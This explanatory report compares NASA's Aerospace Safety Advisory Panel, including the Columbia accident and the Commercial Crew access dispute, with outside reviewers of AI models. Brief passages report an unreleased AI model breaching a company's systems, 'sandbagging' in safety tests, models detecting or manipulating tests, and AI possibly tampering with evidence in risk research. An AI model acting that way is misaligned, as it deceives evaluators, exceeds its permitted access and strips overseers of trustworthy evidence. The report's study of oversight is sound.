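# NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel and the outside reviewers of AI models: who gets to see the safety records

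## Who are the outside reviewers, and what is there for them to review?

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP) is a group of experts that advises NASA on safety. Congress created it in August 1967, seven months after a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), legislators wanted an independent organisation to oversee space flight. NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Annual Reports* (2014), an online archive, goes back to 1971. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, the accident board criticised the panel, and all its members resigned. The panel continued with new members, and Congress began requiring it to report every year to both NASA's head and Congress.

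AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now let private organisations and government institutes test some new models before the public can use them, which the industry calls pre-deployment testing. Like the panel, these outside reviewers examine a risky technology that somebody else builds and runs, and the people who run it decide what to do about the findings. The reviewers see rather different material from the panel, because AI companies don't decide to release a model in the way NASA decided to launch a shuttle.

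### How NASA approved a launch, and what happened to Columbia

NASA's space shuttle was a reusable crewed spacecraft made up of a winged orbiter that carried the crew, two solid rocket boosters, and a large external tank that fed the orbiter's main engines. Every flight had to pass a series of reviews. The last formal one, the flight readiness review, usually took place about two weeks before launch. There NASA and its contractors certified in writing that they had finished the necessary analyses and checks, and they recorded why they accepted the remaining risk. Senior managers then accepted that risk by signing a Certificate of Flight Readiness. For Columbia's last mission, they met on 9 January 2003 and declared themselves ready, leaving one item open until engineers had finished tests on a tie rod assembly. Later doubts went to a smaller management team. The accident board found that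 just after midnight on launch day, this team discussed a ring that joined the boosters to the tank and whose metal had tested below its minimum strength. The rules required the ring to withstand 1.4 times the greatest expected load. The managers waived the rule after looking at an analysis of the loads they expected on this flight.

Columbia lifted off on 16 January, on the shuttle program's 113th flight. At 81.7 seconds a piece of insulating foam about two feet long came off the external tank, and two tenths of a second later it hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour. Nobody noticed the strike until the next day, when analysts reviewed the launch film. A week into the flight, Mission Control told the crew by e-mail that there was "absolutely no concern for entry", since foam had hit orbiters before. But the foam had opened a breach in the wing's leading edge. On 1 February, as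 Columbia reentered the atmosphere, air that was probably hotter than 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit entered the breach and melted the aluminium spar behind it. The orbiter broke up over Texas, and all seven crew members died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Synopsis* concluded that NASA's management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

### How an AI company approves a release

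An AI company's own leaders make deployment decisions, following a safety policy that the company wrote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework under which specialists inside the company draft a report on how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the danger. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for deployment. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees that helps govern the company, are told of the decision afterwards. Both bodies must approve the report, however, if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

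OpenAI's procedure has more stages. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test a new model for dangerous ability in biology and chemistry, in cyberattack and in speeding up AI research, and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, uses this report to decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, staff also compile a Safeguards Report on the protections in place, how well they work and how much risk is left. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the process and, according to OpenAI's (2025) update for the Paris AI summit, may delay a release until it is satisfied.

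Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cyberattack in *Path to Astra*. This is the highest level, and no earlier model had reached it. The 2025 framework had left the safeguards for that level to be decided later.

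These procedures produce a company's internal release records, which consist of test results, risk assessments, incident logs and notes of who recommended what. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, the company writes down why it thinks a model's remaining risk is acceptable and in what foreseeable circumstances that reasoning would no longer hold. The public sees only some of these records. The best-known public document is the system card, in which a company describes a model's tests and safety measures, normally when the model comes out. Anthropic also publishes a version of its risk report every three to six months, with some passages removed for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or keeping dangerous information from people who would use it. At least 200 employees see the full text. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) published the "external-facing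 version" of a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's written justification resembles the rationale that NASA's managers accepted at a flight readiness review. In both, the people who want to go ahead explain why they find the remaining danger tolerable. A shuttle launch happened on a set date, but an AI release is harder to pin down because a company may use a model heavily internally before anyone outside can buy it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore has separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Anthropic publishes its risk reports on a schedule, so the latest one may be months old when a new model appears, although the company promises a separate analysis of any public model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

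The AI papers have no settled form either. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any of the most advanced training runs. Ideally this would be a safety case, the comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI described that as a goal and doubted that anyone could yet make as rigorous a case for AI.

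### The bodies

The panel is by far the oldest of the reviewers. At the time of the Columbia accident, it had nine seats. NASA employees could fill up to four of them, though few had done so in recent years, and most of the support staff also worked for NASA. On the panel's home page, *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, NASA describes the panel's advice as based on direct observation of the agency's operations and decision-making.

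METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, measures how long and difficult a task AI models can carry out on their own, and assesses the dangers that follow. As OpenAI acknowledges, METR was also the first to propose the responsible scaling policy, the type of document that Anthropic now uses. Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, concentrates on deception, such as whether a model hides what it is doing from the people in charge of it. Both are outside testers, private organisations that examine a company's model at its invitation.

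The other two are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British ministry for science and technology and opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

### Access to the thing and access to its records

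Outside reviewers may get to examine a vehicle or model itself, or to read what its makers have written about it. The foam on Columbia is a good example of how the two kinds of access reveal different dangers.

The warning about the shuttle's foam was in the records of earlier flights, and an inspector on the launch pad would probably have found nothing wrong. Of the 72 flights with pictures good enough to tell, the accident board counted seven, including Columbia's last, on which foam had come off the same spot on the tank. After the first loss, in 1983, NASA opened an anomaly report, which meant that somebody had to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the report because technicians had repaired the orbiter's heat tiles, and the review papers contained nothing about fixing the foam. After a loss in 1992, one NASA office classed the damage as an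 accepted risk while another wrote that the foam was not a safety issue. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, foam came off again. Managers turned down a recommendation to log an anomaly, and at the next flight readiness review they accepted a written argument that it was safe to fly with foam loss.

A reader of these papers could have noticed that NASA's offices disagreed and that the problem kept returning. But the program records were incomplete. NASA had missed two of the seven foam losses and found them only when the accident board made it go back through the film. Someone who had read every page would still have had only NASA's opinion on whether foam could break a wing. Finding out took impact tests, which the accident board ran after the crew had died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* lists NASA's habit of relying on past success instead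 of testing among the causes.

Access to an AI model itself means being able to use it. In the simplest form, black-box access, a tester sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, and can learn, for instance, that the model will help plan a cyberattack. But the tester needs the release records to learn whether the company's own staff got the same result two months earlier, whether the public will get the same version of the model, or how the model behaved when employees used it for work. The records have limits too, because a record of a weak test is weak evidence. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to get work out of a model after its release.

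Unlike a shuttle, an AI model may behave differently when it is being inspected. OpenAI's framework has a category for "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use, and Anthropic warns that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. This seems a strong reason for reviewers to want records of a model's everyday behaviour as well as its test results. Those records would not fully solve the problem, because Anthropic also expects that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind its risk assessments. Reviewers would then have to consider whether the systems had tampered with the evidence.

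### Adviser, tester, auditor, regulator

The panel is an adviser. It observes, asks questions and makes recommendations, which NASA can decline to follow. The term "adviser" fits less well after 2003, when Congress told the panel to examine NASA's compliance with the accident board's recommendations, because comparing what an organisation did with what it had to do is an auditor's job.

METR and Apollo Research are testers: they run AI models and report how the models behaved. OpenAI's framework allows outside testers to measure a model's abilities and attack its safeguards, but only when the company judges deeper testing worthwhile and suitable testers are available. It also lets the Safety Advisory Group ask independent experts for an opinion, in which case the experts act as advisers. METR is also hard to classify because it tests models under the kind of company policy that it proposed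 itself.

An auditor checks an organisation's records and claims against a standard and gives an opinion on them. None of the five bodies does this as its main work, but Anthropic has partly created such a role. About once a year it commissions a third party to check whether it followed its own main procedures, though not whether the results were good. It also plans to give outside reviewers its risk reports with few or no redactions and let them publish their criticism. It commits to doing so when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not get all their income from AI companies. Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this yet. An outside tester that takes on such a review acts as an auditor for its duration, and must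 also check which rules applied at the time, because Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

A regulator has legal power to demand information, forbid an activity or punish a breach. UK AISI and CAISI are government bodies but not regulators. Both developed through the voluntary cooperation of companies, and their main work with models is testing. Companies' legal duties come from legislation such as California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both, and it must report certain incidents to the authorities.

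The shuttle had no regulator in this sense, since NASA both ran the program and approved its own launches. In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, proposed something close to one. NASA, the operating contractor, and an independent safety office would each hold one of three "keys" to the Certificate of Flight Readiness, so the safety office could stop any launch. The accident board thought the scheme was imperfect but agreed that an independent body should have the authority to halt preparations for a flight, which the panel has never had.

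A reviewer's role is a poor guide to how much they can do. An adviser with full access to the files may well catch more than a tester who has the model for a few days, and either may find a fault and fail to get anyone to act. A comparison of reviewers therefore has to cover time, access and influence. Time is the number of days or weeks a reviewer has before the launch or release, because a later finding can only help with the next one. Access covers both the system under review and its records. Influence is the difference a finding makes to the decision. It is the hardest of the three to measure, since an agency or company may change course without recording whose argument persuaded it.

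## What NASA records can the panel see, and who decides?

The panel has no legal right to demand documents, so it sees only the program records that NASA's managers agree to show it. They have usually cooperated. But for several years before 2015 they withheld information on the Commercial Crew Program, through which NASA buys flights for its astronauts from private companies, and the panel told Congress that it couldn't judge whether those flights would be safe.

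### The law and the charter

The panel's legal basis is one section of Title 51 of the U.S. Code, *National and Commercial Space Programs*. The panel can still have no more than nine members, and no more than four of them can be NASA employees. The Administrator, who heads NASA, appoints the members for six-year terms, and they choose their own chair.

Under this section, the panel must "review safety studies and operations plans referred to it" and report on them. It must also advise the Administrator and Congress on the hazards of NASA's facilities and planned operations, on the adequacy of its safety standards, and on management and culture where they affect safety. The panel does whatever else the Administrator asks.

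The panel's duty to review covers only studies "referred to it," and Congress didn't require NASA to refer any particular study. The duty to advise on hazards has no such condition, so members may raise any danger they learn of. But Congress gave them no power to make NASA or its contractors produce papers or answer questions, or to stop a launch. If they find something urgent, the most they can do is report it immediately instead of waiting for the next regular report.

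Federal law also requires outside committees that advise an agency to have a charter, and the Administrator has to renew the panel's charter every two years. Under the 2023 version of NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, a full-time NASA employee serves as the panel's executive director, calls and adjourns all its meetings, and approves the agendas. The panel therefore can't formally meet without a NASA official, though such rules are normal for federal advisory committees and don't show that NASA interferes with the panel's conclusions.

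The Administrator's control over membership has mattered more. In April 2001 NASA adopted a charter that required members to rotate, and soon afterwards it asked two consultants and five of the nine members to step down. A sixth member left around then. The panel's *Annual Report for 2001* (2002) recorded that these departures delayed the panel's work, and that the new people were only becoming fully involved as the year ended. The damage seems to have been limited, because the panel had a succession plan, promoted five of its own consultants to members, and finished most of the inquiries it had planned. Still, NASA had replaced most of its outside safety advisers in a few months, less than two years before the loss of Columbia.

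That report also quotes the original 1967 law, under which the panel advised the Administrator alone. In November 2003, after all the members had resigned, Administrator Sean O'Keefe signed a new charter, reproduced in SpaceRef's *NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Committee Charter 18 November 2003* (2003). The charter kept this arrangement, and any advice for NASA's safety managers had to go through the Administrator. In 2005, Congress changed the law to make itself a recipient of the panel's advice, add management and culture to the panel's subjects, and require an annual report.

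| | Charter of November 2003 | Charter of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the panel advises | The Administrator | The Administrator and Congress |
| Regular reports | Quarterly, to the Administrator | Annual, to the Administrator and Congress |
| Members' terms | Two years, renewable up to six | Six years |
| NASA office that supplies staff and money | Safety and Mission Assurance | International and Interagency Relations |
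| Estimated yearly cost | $555,000 | $725,000 |
| Staff | Three work-years | Two full-time posts |

NASA's *ASAP Reports* archive reflects these changes, with nothing for 2003, quarterly reports for 2004 and 2005, and an annual report again for 2006. The panel still cites the 2005 law when it submits its findings, as in the letter at the front of its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Congress could already read the panel's reports before 2005 because they were public. The new law made advising Congress part of the panel's job, so the panel could turn to Congress if an Administrator ignored it.

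The change of supporting office was probably an improvement as well. The Office of Safety and Mission Assurance writes many of NASA's safety rules, so in 2003 the panel relied for staff and money on an office whose work it was supposed to review. The budget, however, was roughly a fifth smaller in 2023 than in 2003, after adjusting for a rise of about two thirds in US consumer prices. It has to cover two salaries, report writing, travel and meeting logistics. An undated charter on NASA's current website gives an even lower figure, $700,000. By comparison, the Commercial Crew Program, just one of the programs the panel reviews, was expected to cost NASA more than $8 billion.

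### Meetings, visits and numbered recommendations

The panel meets about four times a year, usually at a NASA center, to gather facts and hold a public meeting. According to its *Annual Report for 2016* (2017), it met that year at the Kennedy, Marshall and Johnson space centers and at NASA headquarters. Members also visited five other NASA sites, Boeing's and SpaceX's commercial space facilities, and several firms at the Mojave spaceport. They held five day-long reviews with engineers, safety staff and others who do the detailed work. These reviews are probably the panel's best chance of hearing something that a manager's summary left out.

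Panel members don't normally carry out specialised studies or detailed technical analyses. They depend on what NASA and its contractors tell them and judge it by their own experience. A recent meeting shows the difficulty. In October 2026 the panel announced that it would recommend a re-examination of Artemis IV, the mission on which NASA plans to land astronauts on the Moon for the first time since 1972. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) reported that panel member Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut, was worried about how many things NASA would be trying for the first time. He also said somebody had told the panel that SpaceX would need 22 launches to supply the lander with propellant. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied on social media that the number was six to eight. The panel has no staff who could do the calculation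 to settle such a question.

Precourt's other objections didn't depend on the disputed number. NASA was requiring only one uncrewed test of the lander, which would have to touch down and restart its engine but not show that it could take off and return to lunar orbit. The panel wanted a detailed test plan for every objective. Members could make this argument from NASA's requirements, without any of the companies' engineering data.

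The panel sends NASA formal recommendations numbered by year, meeting and item, so 2008-02-07 was the seventh from the second meeting of 2008. NASA replies in writing, and the panel then comments, asks for more, or closes the recommendation. The panel began labelling NASA's responses "open", "closed" or "continuing" in its report for 2000. NASA's *Recommendations*, a public table, lists the dates of the letters and the status of each item from 2008 to 2022. The panel issued 26 recommendations in 2008 but only one to four a year from 2015 to 2021. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that it was finding fewer problems, because the subjects also became broader. In 2008 the panel wanted collision-avoidance equipment on NASA's aircraft, while by 2021 it was making recommendations about the agency's strategic vision.

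### One recommendation from 2008 to 2010

Recommendation 2008-02-07 is a good one to follow because a letter from Bolden (2010), then NASA's Administrator, contains much of the correspondence. On 31 July 2008 the panel urged NASA to finish its accident reviews faster. It also wanted the agency to analyse mishaps for common causes, across NASA and at each centre, and to brief senior leaders on the results. It asked for a tracking system to make sure NASA acted on the lessons of failed flights, as it already did for accidents on the ground.

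NASA replied in December with a list of actions. It had started presenting mishap trends to senior managers every month, and it promised that new software for recording the causes of serious accidents would be ready by August 2009. In February 2009 the panel wrote that it was "extremely pleased". However, some of the work wasn't due until the middle of the year, and members couldn't open some of the websites NASA had cited. They asked for a briefing in the summer. They also wanted to know whether the new process covered failures in flight, which NASA's answer had left unclear.

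NASA gave the briefing in July 2009 but apparently didn't settle the question about flights, because the panel asked it again in the last quarter of the year. Bolden answered in March 2010. By then NASA had finished the software but had entered causes for only 41 of the 86 serious cases since 2004, and it now expected to finish in August 2010. Bolden also confirmed that a mission failure counted as a mishap and went through the same investigation. A lesser fault could be an "in-flight anomaly", which engineers had to investigate and program boards, with safety officials present, had to review before the next flight.

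Managers hadn't logged the foam loss of October 2002 as an anomaly. A similar omission was still possible under the procedure in Bolden's answer, because it began only after somebody had classified the incident, and he acknowledged that classification involved judgement. The panel replied in April, NASA wrote again in September, and the panel's last letter is dated 16 November 2010. The recommendation is now closed, but that took more than two years, although NASA had agreed with most of it from the beginning.

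Another recommendation took longer and changed NASA's rules. In its report for 2013, published in January 2014, the panel called on the agency to accept risks formally and to hold someone accountable for them. Joseph Dyer, the retired vice admiral who chaired the panel, said in NASA's press release that such risks also needed to be explained to NASA's staff, Congress and the public. SpacePolicyOnline's *ASAP Minces No Words on "Accretion of Risk" in NASA Programs* reported in January 2016 that the panel still saw "little detectable movement". That year NASA issued a directive that satisfied the panel. The panel had asked that whoever accepts a risk state the reason and the expected benefit, examine all the alternatives, record the possible consequences, explain the decision to the workforce and sign for it. Such a rule would have required the managers who accepted foam loss in 2002 to set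 out the alternatives as well.

The panel closes a recommendation when it accepts NASA's answer or replaces the recommendation with a new one, so closing one doesn't prove that the problem has gone away. For example, the recommendation "Commercial Crew Safety Certification Process" is closed, and the panel's last letter on it dates from October 2012. Just over two years later, the panel reported that it couldn't tell whether that process was adequate.

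### The Commercial Crew Program

After NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, its astronauts could reach the International Space Station only on Russian Soyuz capsules. By 2015 a seat cost $76 million. NASA paid American companies to develop replacements, and in September 2014 it awarded the final development contracts to Boeing and SpaceX. The companies designed the spacecraft and could propose alternatives to NASA's safety standards for NASA to accept or reject.

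Dyer thought the program was caught between two ways of doing business. When NASA buys an ordinary satellite launch, it can oversee the contractor lightly because the product has already proved reliable in the market. When it manages a development, it examines the contractor's work closely. With commercial crew, NASA was trying to act as a customer for spacecraft that had never carried anyone. To judge whether this was safe, the panel needed the companies' requests for exceptions to the standards and NASA's reasons for granting them. It asked for this material but didn't receive it in 2014.

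The panel put its complaint at the front of its annual report for 2014, published on 28 January 2015. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Criticizes Commercial Crew Program for Lack of Openness* quotes the panel as saying it was "unable to offer any informed opinion" on whether the certification process was adequate or the program safe enough. The panel said this was because NASA had denied it timely access to information. In a chart of nine areas, it marked only openness about risk in red, its colour for long-standing problems and for problems that NASA hadn't adequately addressed. It didn't conclude that either spacecraft was unsafe.

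The panel had been asking for several years. Dyer, in *Statement of Vice Admiral Joseph W. Dyer, USN (Retired)*, his written testimony to Congress, listed the answers it had received from NASA's director of commercial spaceflight development, in the order in which they came:

1. NASA was still defining how it would buy the service.
2. The information belonged to a decision that NASA hadn't made yet.
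3. An investigation was still going on.
4. The information might affect the choice between bidders.
5. Somebody had filed a protest against the award.

Dyer accepted that all of these statements were true, but he objected that NASA had used them as reasons to refuse when it could have looked for a way to share the information relevant to safety. He added that panel members are special government employees, who serve part-time or temporarily, so NASA would have been sharing the material within the government.

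NASA had some grounds for caution. Companies were competing for contracts worth billions of dollars, and a leak of one bidder's plans could have helped another or given a loser reason to sue. According to SpacePolicyOnline, NASA said that the program was commercial and that it had to work out which of the companies' proprietary information it could share. This explains the fourth and fifth answers better than the others. When NASA gave the first answer, it had not yet settled how to run the purchase, but it could at least have described how it meant to certify the spacecraft.

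The companies' openness also counts against NASA's explanation. At a hearing on 27 February 2015 (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *The Commercial Crew Program*, 2015), Boeing's program manager, John Mulholland, said he had promised Dyer any information on Boeing's products, whether or not NASA could provide it. Garrett Reisman of SpaceX said the panel had a standing invitation to the company's factory. Dyer agreed that the contractors had been open and said NASA controlled the information. He blamed an inexperienced program director who was "right-hearted, but wrong-headed" in thinking that his first duty was to protect the program from criticism.

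Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, gave the committee figures on the safety exceptions but didn't defend the refusals. NASA had accepted 55 per cent of the companies' alternative standards outright and rejected 5 per cent. Fifty-three per cent of the proposals for other ways to control hazards or verify the design still needed work. Dyer, the chair of NASA's safety panel, told the committee that the panel didn't yet understand which waivers NASA had granted, beyond what Gerstenmaier had said at the public hearing that morning.

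Gerstenmaier promised the panel access to all the contract details on these exceptions. Donna Edwards, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked when the panel would have what it needed. "Immediately," he said, adding that NASA had already handed over a good deal in January. Dyer said the first delivery had been "gigabytes of data" with no guide to what mattered, which was of little use to a panel with two staff members and part-time experts. More detailed briefings followed, but at the time of the hearing the panel still couldn't say whether the certification process was sound.

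The panel had no power to force the change, so the pressure had to come from elsewhere. Before the report came out, Bolden had promised to remove the barriers, but Dyer said that the situation began to improve only after publication. Congress then gave NASA a reason not to slip back, because NASA was asking it for $1.2 billion for the program in the next budget, over $400 million more than it had received for 2015. The subcommittee's chairman, Steven Palazzo, said that withholding information from the panel or from Congress was unacceptable, and that his committee had faced similar problems for a year and a half. Access improved over the next two years. In January 2016 SpacePolicyOnline reported that Dyer saw a significant improvement, though the panel still complained of late hazard reports and informal design decisions in the program. In its report for 2016, the panel thanked NASA for its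 open communications, and two of that year's day-long reviews dealt with how the agency would certify the companies' spacecraft to carry people.

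## What had the panel told NASA before Columbia?

Between 1995 and 2002 the panel warned NASA about complacency, tight budgets, ageing equipment, the loss of experienced staff and the weak position of the agency's safety offices. It also kept assuring NASA that the shuttle was safe to fly for the time being. It did not mention foam loss in its reports for 2001 and 2002, the last two it finished before the accident.

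### The "mature" shuttle and the single contractor

The shuttle program lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in the decade before the accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), and NASA's leaders looked for cheaper ways to run it. Early in 1995 a review team under Christopher Kraft, a former director of the Johnson Space Center, advised them to hand shuttle operations to a single contractor. In the Kraft Report, the team described the shuttle as a "mature" system that NASA could supervise less closely.

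In May 1995 the panel wrote that this description "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps." The shuttle had flown fewer than 70 times by then. NASA had heard similar criticism after the shuttle Challenger broke apart during launch in 1986, when a presidential commission concluded that managers might have forgotten they were still running a research and development program. Richard Truly, who headed space flight at NASA when the shuttle returned to service in 1988, said the agency would always have to treat the shuttle as one.

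NASA went ahead with the single contractor, signing the Space Flight Operations Contract on 30 September 1996 with United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Rockwell and Lockheed Martin. The White House had asked whether cutting staff and costs in this way was safe, and NASA's Administrator, Daniel Goldin, had assigned the question to the panel in June. The panel delivered its answer on 21 November, seven weeks after NASA signed.

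The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Review of Issues Associated with Safe Operation and Management* (1996) opens with a letter telling Goldin that the changes had not "inadvertently created unacceptable flight or ground risks." The panel was less content than that sentence suggests. It made 22 recommendations, and much of its reasoning was about what would happen later. It thought the new arrangement would work at first because the people running it had known and trusted one another for years. The real test would come when those people left, and the panel told NASA not to be misled by early success. It also pointed out that the contract's financial rewards and penalties might lead the company to behave in ways nobody had foreseen.

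Panel members were uneasy about how workers would raise safety concerns. NASA's own staff had worked beside the contractor's people on most critical tasks, so anyone reluctant to take a problem to the boss could tell a NASA colleague. Under the contract, NASA would rely more on statistics and periodic checks, and the panel urged NASA to keep staff on the work floor. The contractor's safety staff still answered to the managers whose work they checked. Several people the panel interviewed said NASA had lost a chance to change this. The panel agreed, but thought another reorganisation so soon might do more harm than good.

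Under the new rules for handling faults, the contractor could class a fault as "in-family" and repair it without asking NASA if engineers had seen and resolved it before, or if it didn't involve a critical safety function. A new or critical fault was "out-of-family", and NASA had to take part in the decision. Because the classification determined whether NASA was involved, the panel recommended that the contractor report every anomaly with its proposed classification, and that NASA have the final say.

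This would have been a sensible protection against a careless or greedy contractor, but a weaker one against a mistake that NASA shared, such as accepting foam loss.

A month after the review, the public could read its summary and all 22 recommendations in *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Review of Shuttle Program Risks* (Cowing, 1996), posted on NASA Watch, an independent website.

### The removals of 2001

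In its report for 2000, delivered in February 2001, the panel worried mainly that NASA was not planning far enough ahead. The agency's plans for the shuttle ran only to 2012, and the panel doubted that a replacement would be ready by then. It asked NASA to plan for as long as the shuttle would really have to fly, so that safety improvements would be worth paying for. NASA agreed that the shuttle would probably fly until at least 2020. In its next report, the panel left the recommendation open because outside constraints had "negated" NASA's good answer.

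NASA was changing the panel at about the same time. The activity log in the panel's report for 2001 lists discussions about its charter on 13 February. NASA adopted the new charter in April and soon afterward asked five members to step down. One other member also left. Comparing the report's lists of names with later press coverage shows that he was Bernard Kauderer, a retired vice admiral.

The dispute over the removals became widely known two days after Columbia broke up. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, carried a Reuters summary of a *New York Times* article reporting that Kauderer had resigned because he was so upset by the dismissals. Some of those involved said NASA had wanted to suppress their criticism. NASA conceded that it had forced the members out, but said it had changed the charter to bring in younger and more skilled people. A spokeswoman denied that this had anything to do with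 "shooting the messenger".

The timing gives the members' account some support, since NASA acted within weeks of a critical report. But the strongest warnings that newspapers quoted in 2003 came after the removals and can't have provoked them. NASA also left the chair, Richard Blomberg, in place. He criticised the agency's plans before Congress twice in the following year, so if NASA was trying to silence the panel, it failed.

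Whatever the motive for the removals, the panel lost much of its experience. At least five of the eight people who left in 2001 had signed the 1996 review. Blomberg and the other two remaining members retired during 2002, so by Columbia's last launch, nobody who had been a full member at the start of 2001 was still on the panel. Some of the new members had been consultants since the late 1990s, which must have reduced the loss.

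### Blomberg's warnings to Congress

Blomberg testified to a Senate subcommittee on 6 September 2001. The transcript, *Shuttle Safety* (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, 2004), shows that the senators already shared much of his concern. Bill Nelson, who had asked for the hearing, said NASA planned to cancel or defer all but one of the shuttle's pending safety upgrades. He also described a net to protect workers from concrete falling from the ceiling of the building where NASA assembled its shuttles.

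Blomberg said that improvements to the shuttle, the ground facilities, the supply of spare parts, and the workforce all needed money and attention. His main example was the auxiliary power unit, which ran on hydrazine, a toxic fuel that ground crews could handle only in protective suits. An electric version would have reduced the danger on the ground and in flight, and the panel expected it to reduce risk more than any other proposed improvement to the orbiter. But the design had become too heavy and expensive, and NASA had cut the project back to a technology study. Reviving it would have taken money the program needed to fly safely in the present. Blomberg said that safety "should be foremost forever" and thought that no program should have to make such a choice.

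Blomberg also said the panel didn't believe NASA had compromised safety so far. The program had always met its requirements for acceptable risk, he said, but it increasingly relied on the ingenuity of experienced people who would soon retire. As the equipment wore out and these people left, NASA would have to accept more risk or ground the fleet. In the same month William Readdy, a senior NASA space flight official, told Congress that the agency had reduced the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. The two statements are compatible, because Readdy was describing past improvements and Blomberg was worried about the next twenty years.

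The panel made the same argument at greater length in its report for 2001, which it sent to NASA in March 2002. It wrote that its "safety concerns have never been greater", although it judged that NASA was managing current risks well. The report's first finding was that present and proposed budgets weren't enough even to keep the risk from rising.

One of the panel's more concrete examples was the engineering drawings for the orbiters. When engineers change a part, they may issue a separate order and update the drawing later, so anyone using the drawing has to look up the orders as well. Aerospace companies commonly allow no more than five such orders per drawing. In February 2000, the orbiters had 1,500 drawings with more than ten. By the end of 2002 the number had passed 1,600, and NASA had committed to updating 59 of the most frequently used ones by the end of 2003. In an August 2002 paper,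 panel members wrote that they couldn't overstate the importance of fixing this, because an engineer who missed one order could give technicians the wrong instructions.

The panel also worried about Boeing's plan to move its engineering support for the orbiters from California to Texas and Florida. Far fewer experienced people had agreed to move than the company expected. A year later the panel called the transfer successful but noted that some replacements were still in training.

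On 18 April 2002 Blomberg used stronger language before a House subcommittee. According to the Reuters report in Dawn, he said he had "never been as worried for space shuttle safety" and that NASA's approach was "planting the seeds for future danger". He said he was not worried about the current flight or the next one or two, but that nobody would know for sure when the safety margin had become too thin. Columbia's last launch was the fourth shuttle launch after his testimony.

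Blomberg warned of a gradual decline caused by old equipment, deferred repairs and retirements. People often remember his warning as a prediction of the accident, and in a general way it was. But the foam problem dated from 1983, when the shuttle was new, and more money for the upgrades on the panel's list might not have fixed it.

### "NASA is safe"

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel finished its next report, the *Annual Report for 2002* (2003), before the accident and published it in March 2003. In a notice at the front, the panel expresses grief for the crew and explains that it made no other changes because of the loss. The report is therefore a good record of what the panel's members thought just before Columbia flew.

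Under a new chair, Shirley McCarty, the panel was much more positive than it had been a year earlier. It wrote that NASA had kept safety as its first objective and made "excellent progress" in dealing with the panel's concerns. It found the flight readiness reviews disciplined and complete, and saw no sign that workers were reluctant to raise problems. The board that investigated the Columbia accident later reached very different conclusions.

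NASA had given the panel some reasons to be satisfied. It had extended the shuttle's planned life, as the panel had been asking, and started a program to work out what that would require. It had also ended a hiring freeze and funded the first stage of a cockpit upgrade. Blomberg's retirement may have affected the tone as well, and the reports alone don't show how much each influence mattered. The panel also closed three of the previous year's recommendations, on budgets, spare parts and ground facilities. It had printed them as "continuing" by mistake, and corrected this in an errata note dated 24 March 2003, seven weeks after the accident. But it had made a new recommendation about the facilities, because NASA's repair backlog was still growing.

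The panel wrote "NASA is safe" while criticising where safety staff were placed in the organisation, before it proposed changes. It then explained that everybody at NASA aspired to be safe and to protect lives. The panel seems to have been defending people's intentions so that its criticism of the structure wouldn't sound like an accusation. The wording was still far too broad, because good intentions don't make an organisation safe.

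The panel was concerned that safety offices "no longer have independent lines of reporting and funding". After Challenger, the presidential commission had recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority over all NASA safety work. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and each space center kept its own safety staff under the center's director. In 2002 NASA moved control of the shuttle program from Johnson to headquarters and rearranged the safety offices at the same time, which left people unsure who should report to whom.

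A change in accounting added to the problem. From the 2004 financial year, NASA planned to charge programs the full cost of the staff and facilities they used. Safety offices had counted as shared overhead, so safety staff would cost programs more, and a program with the same money would get fewer of them. Other agencies had made this change and found that they had underfunded essential shared work. The panel asked NASA to prevent this from happening to safety and to give the safety units independent funding.

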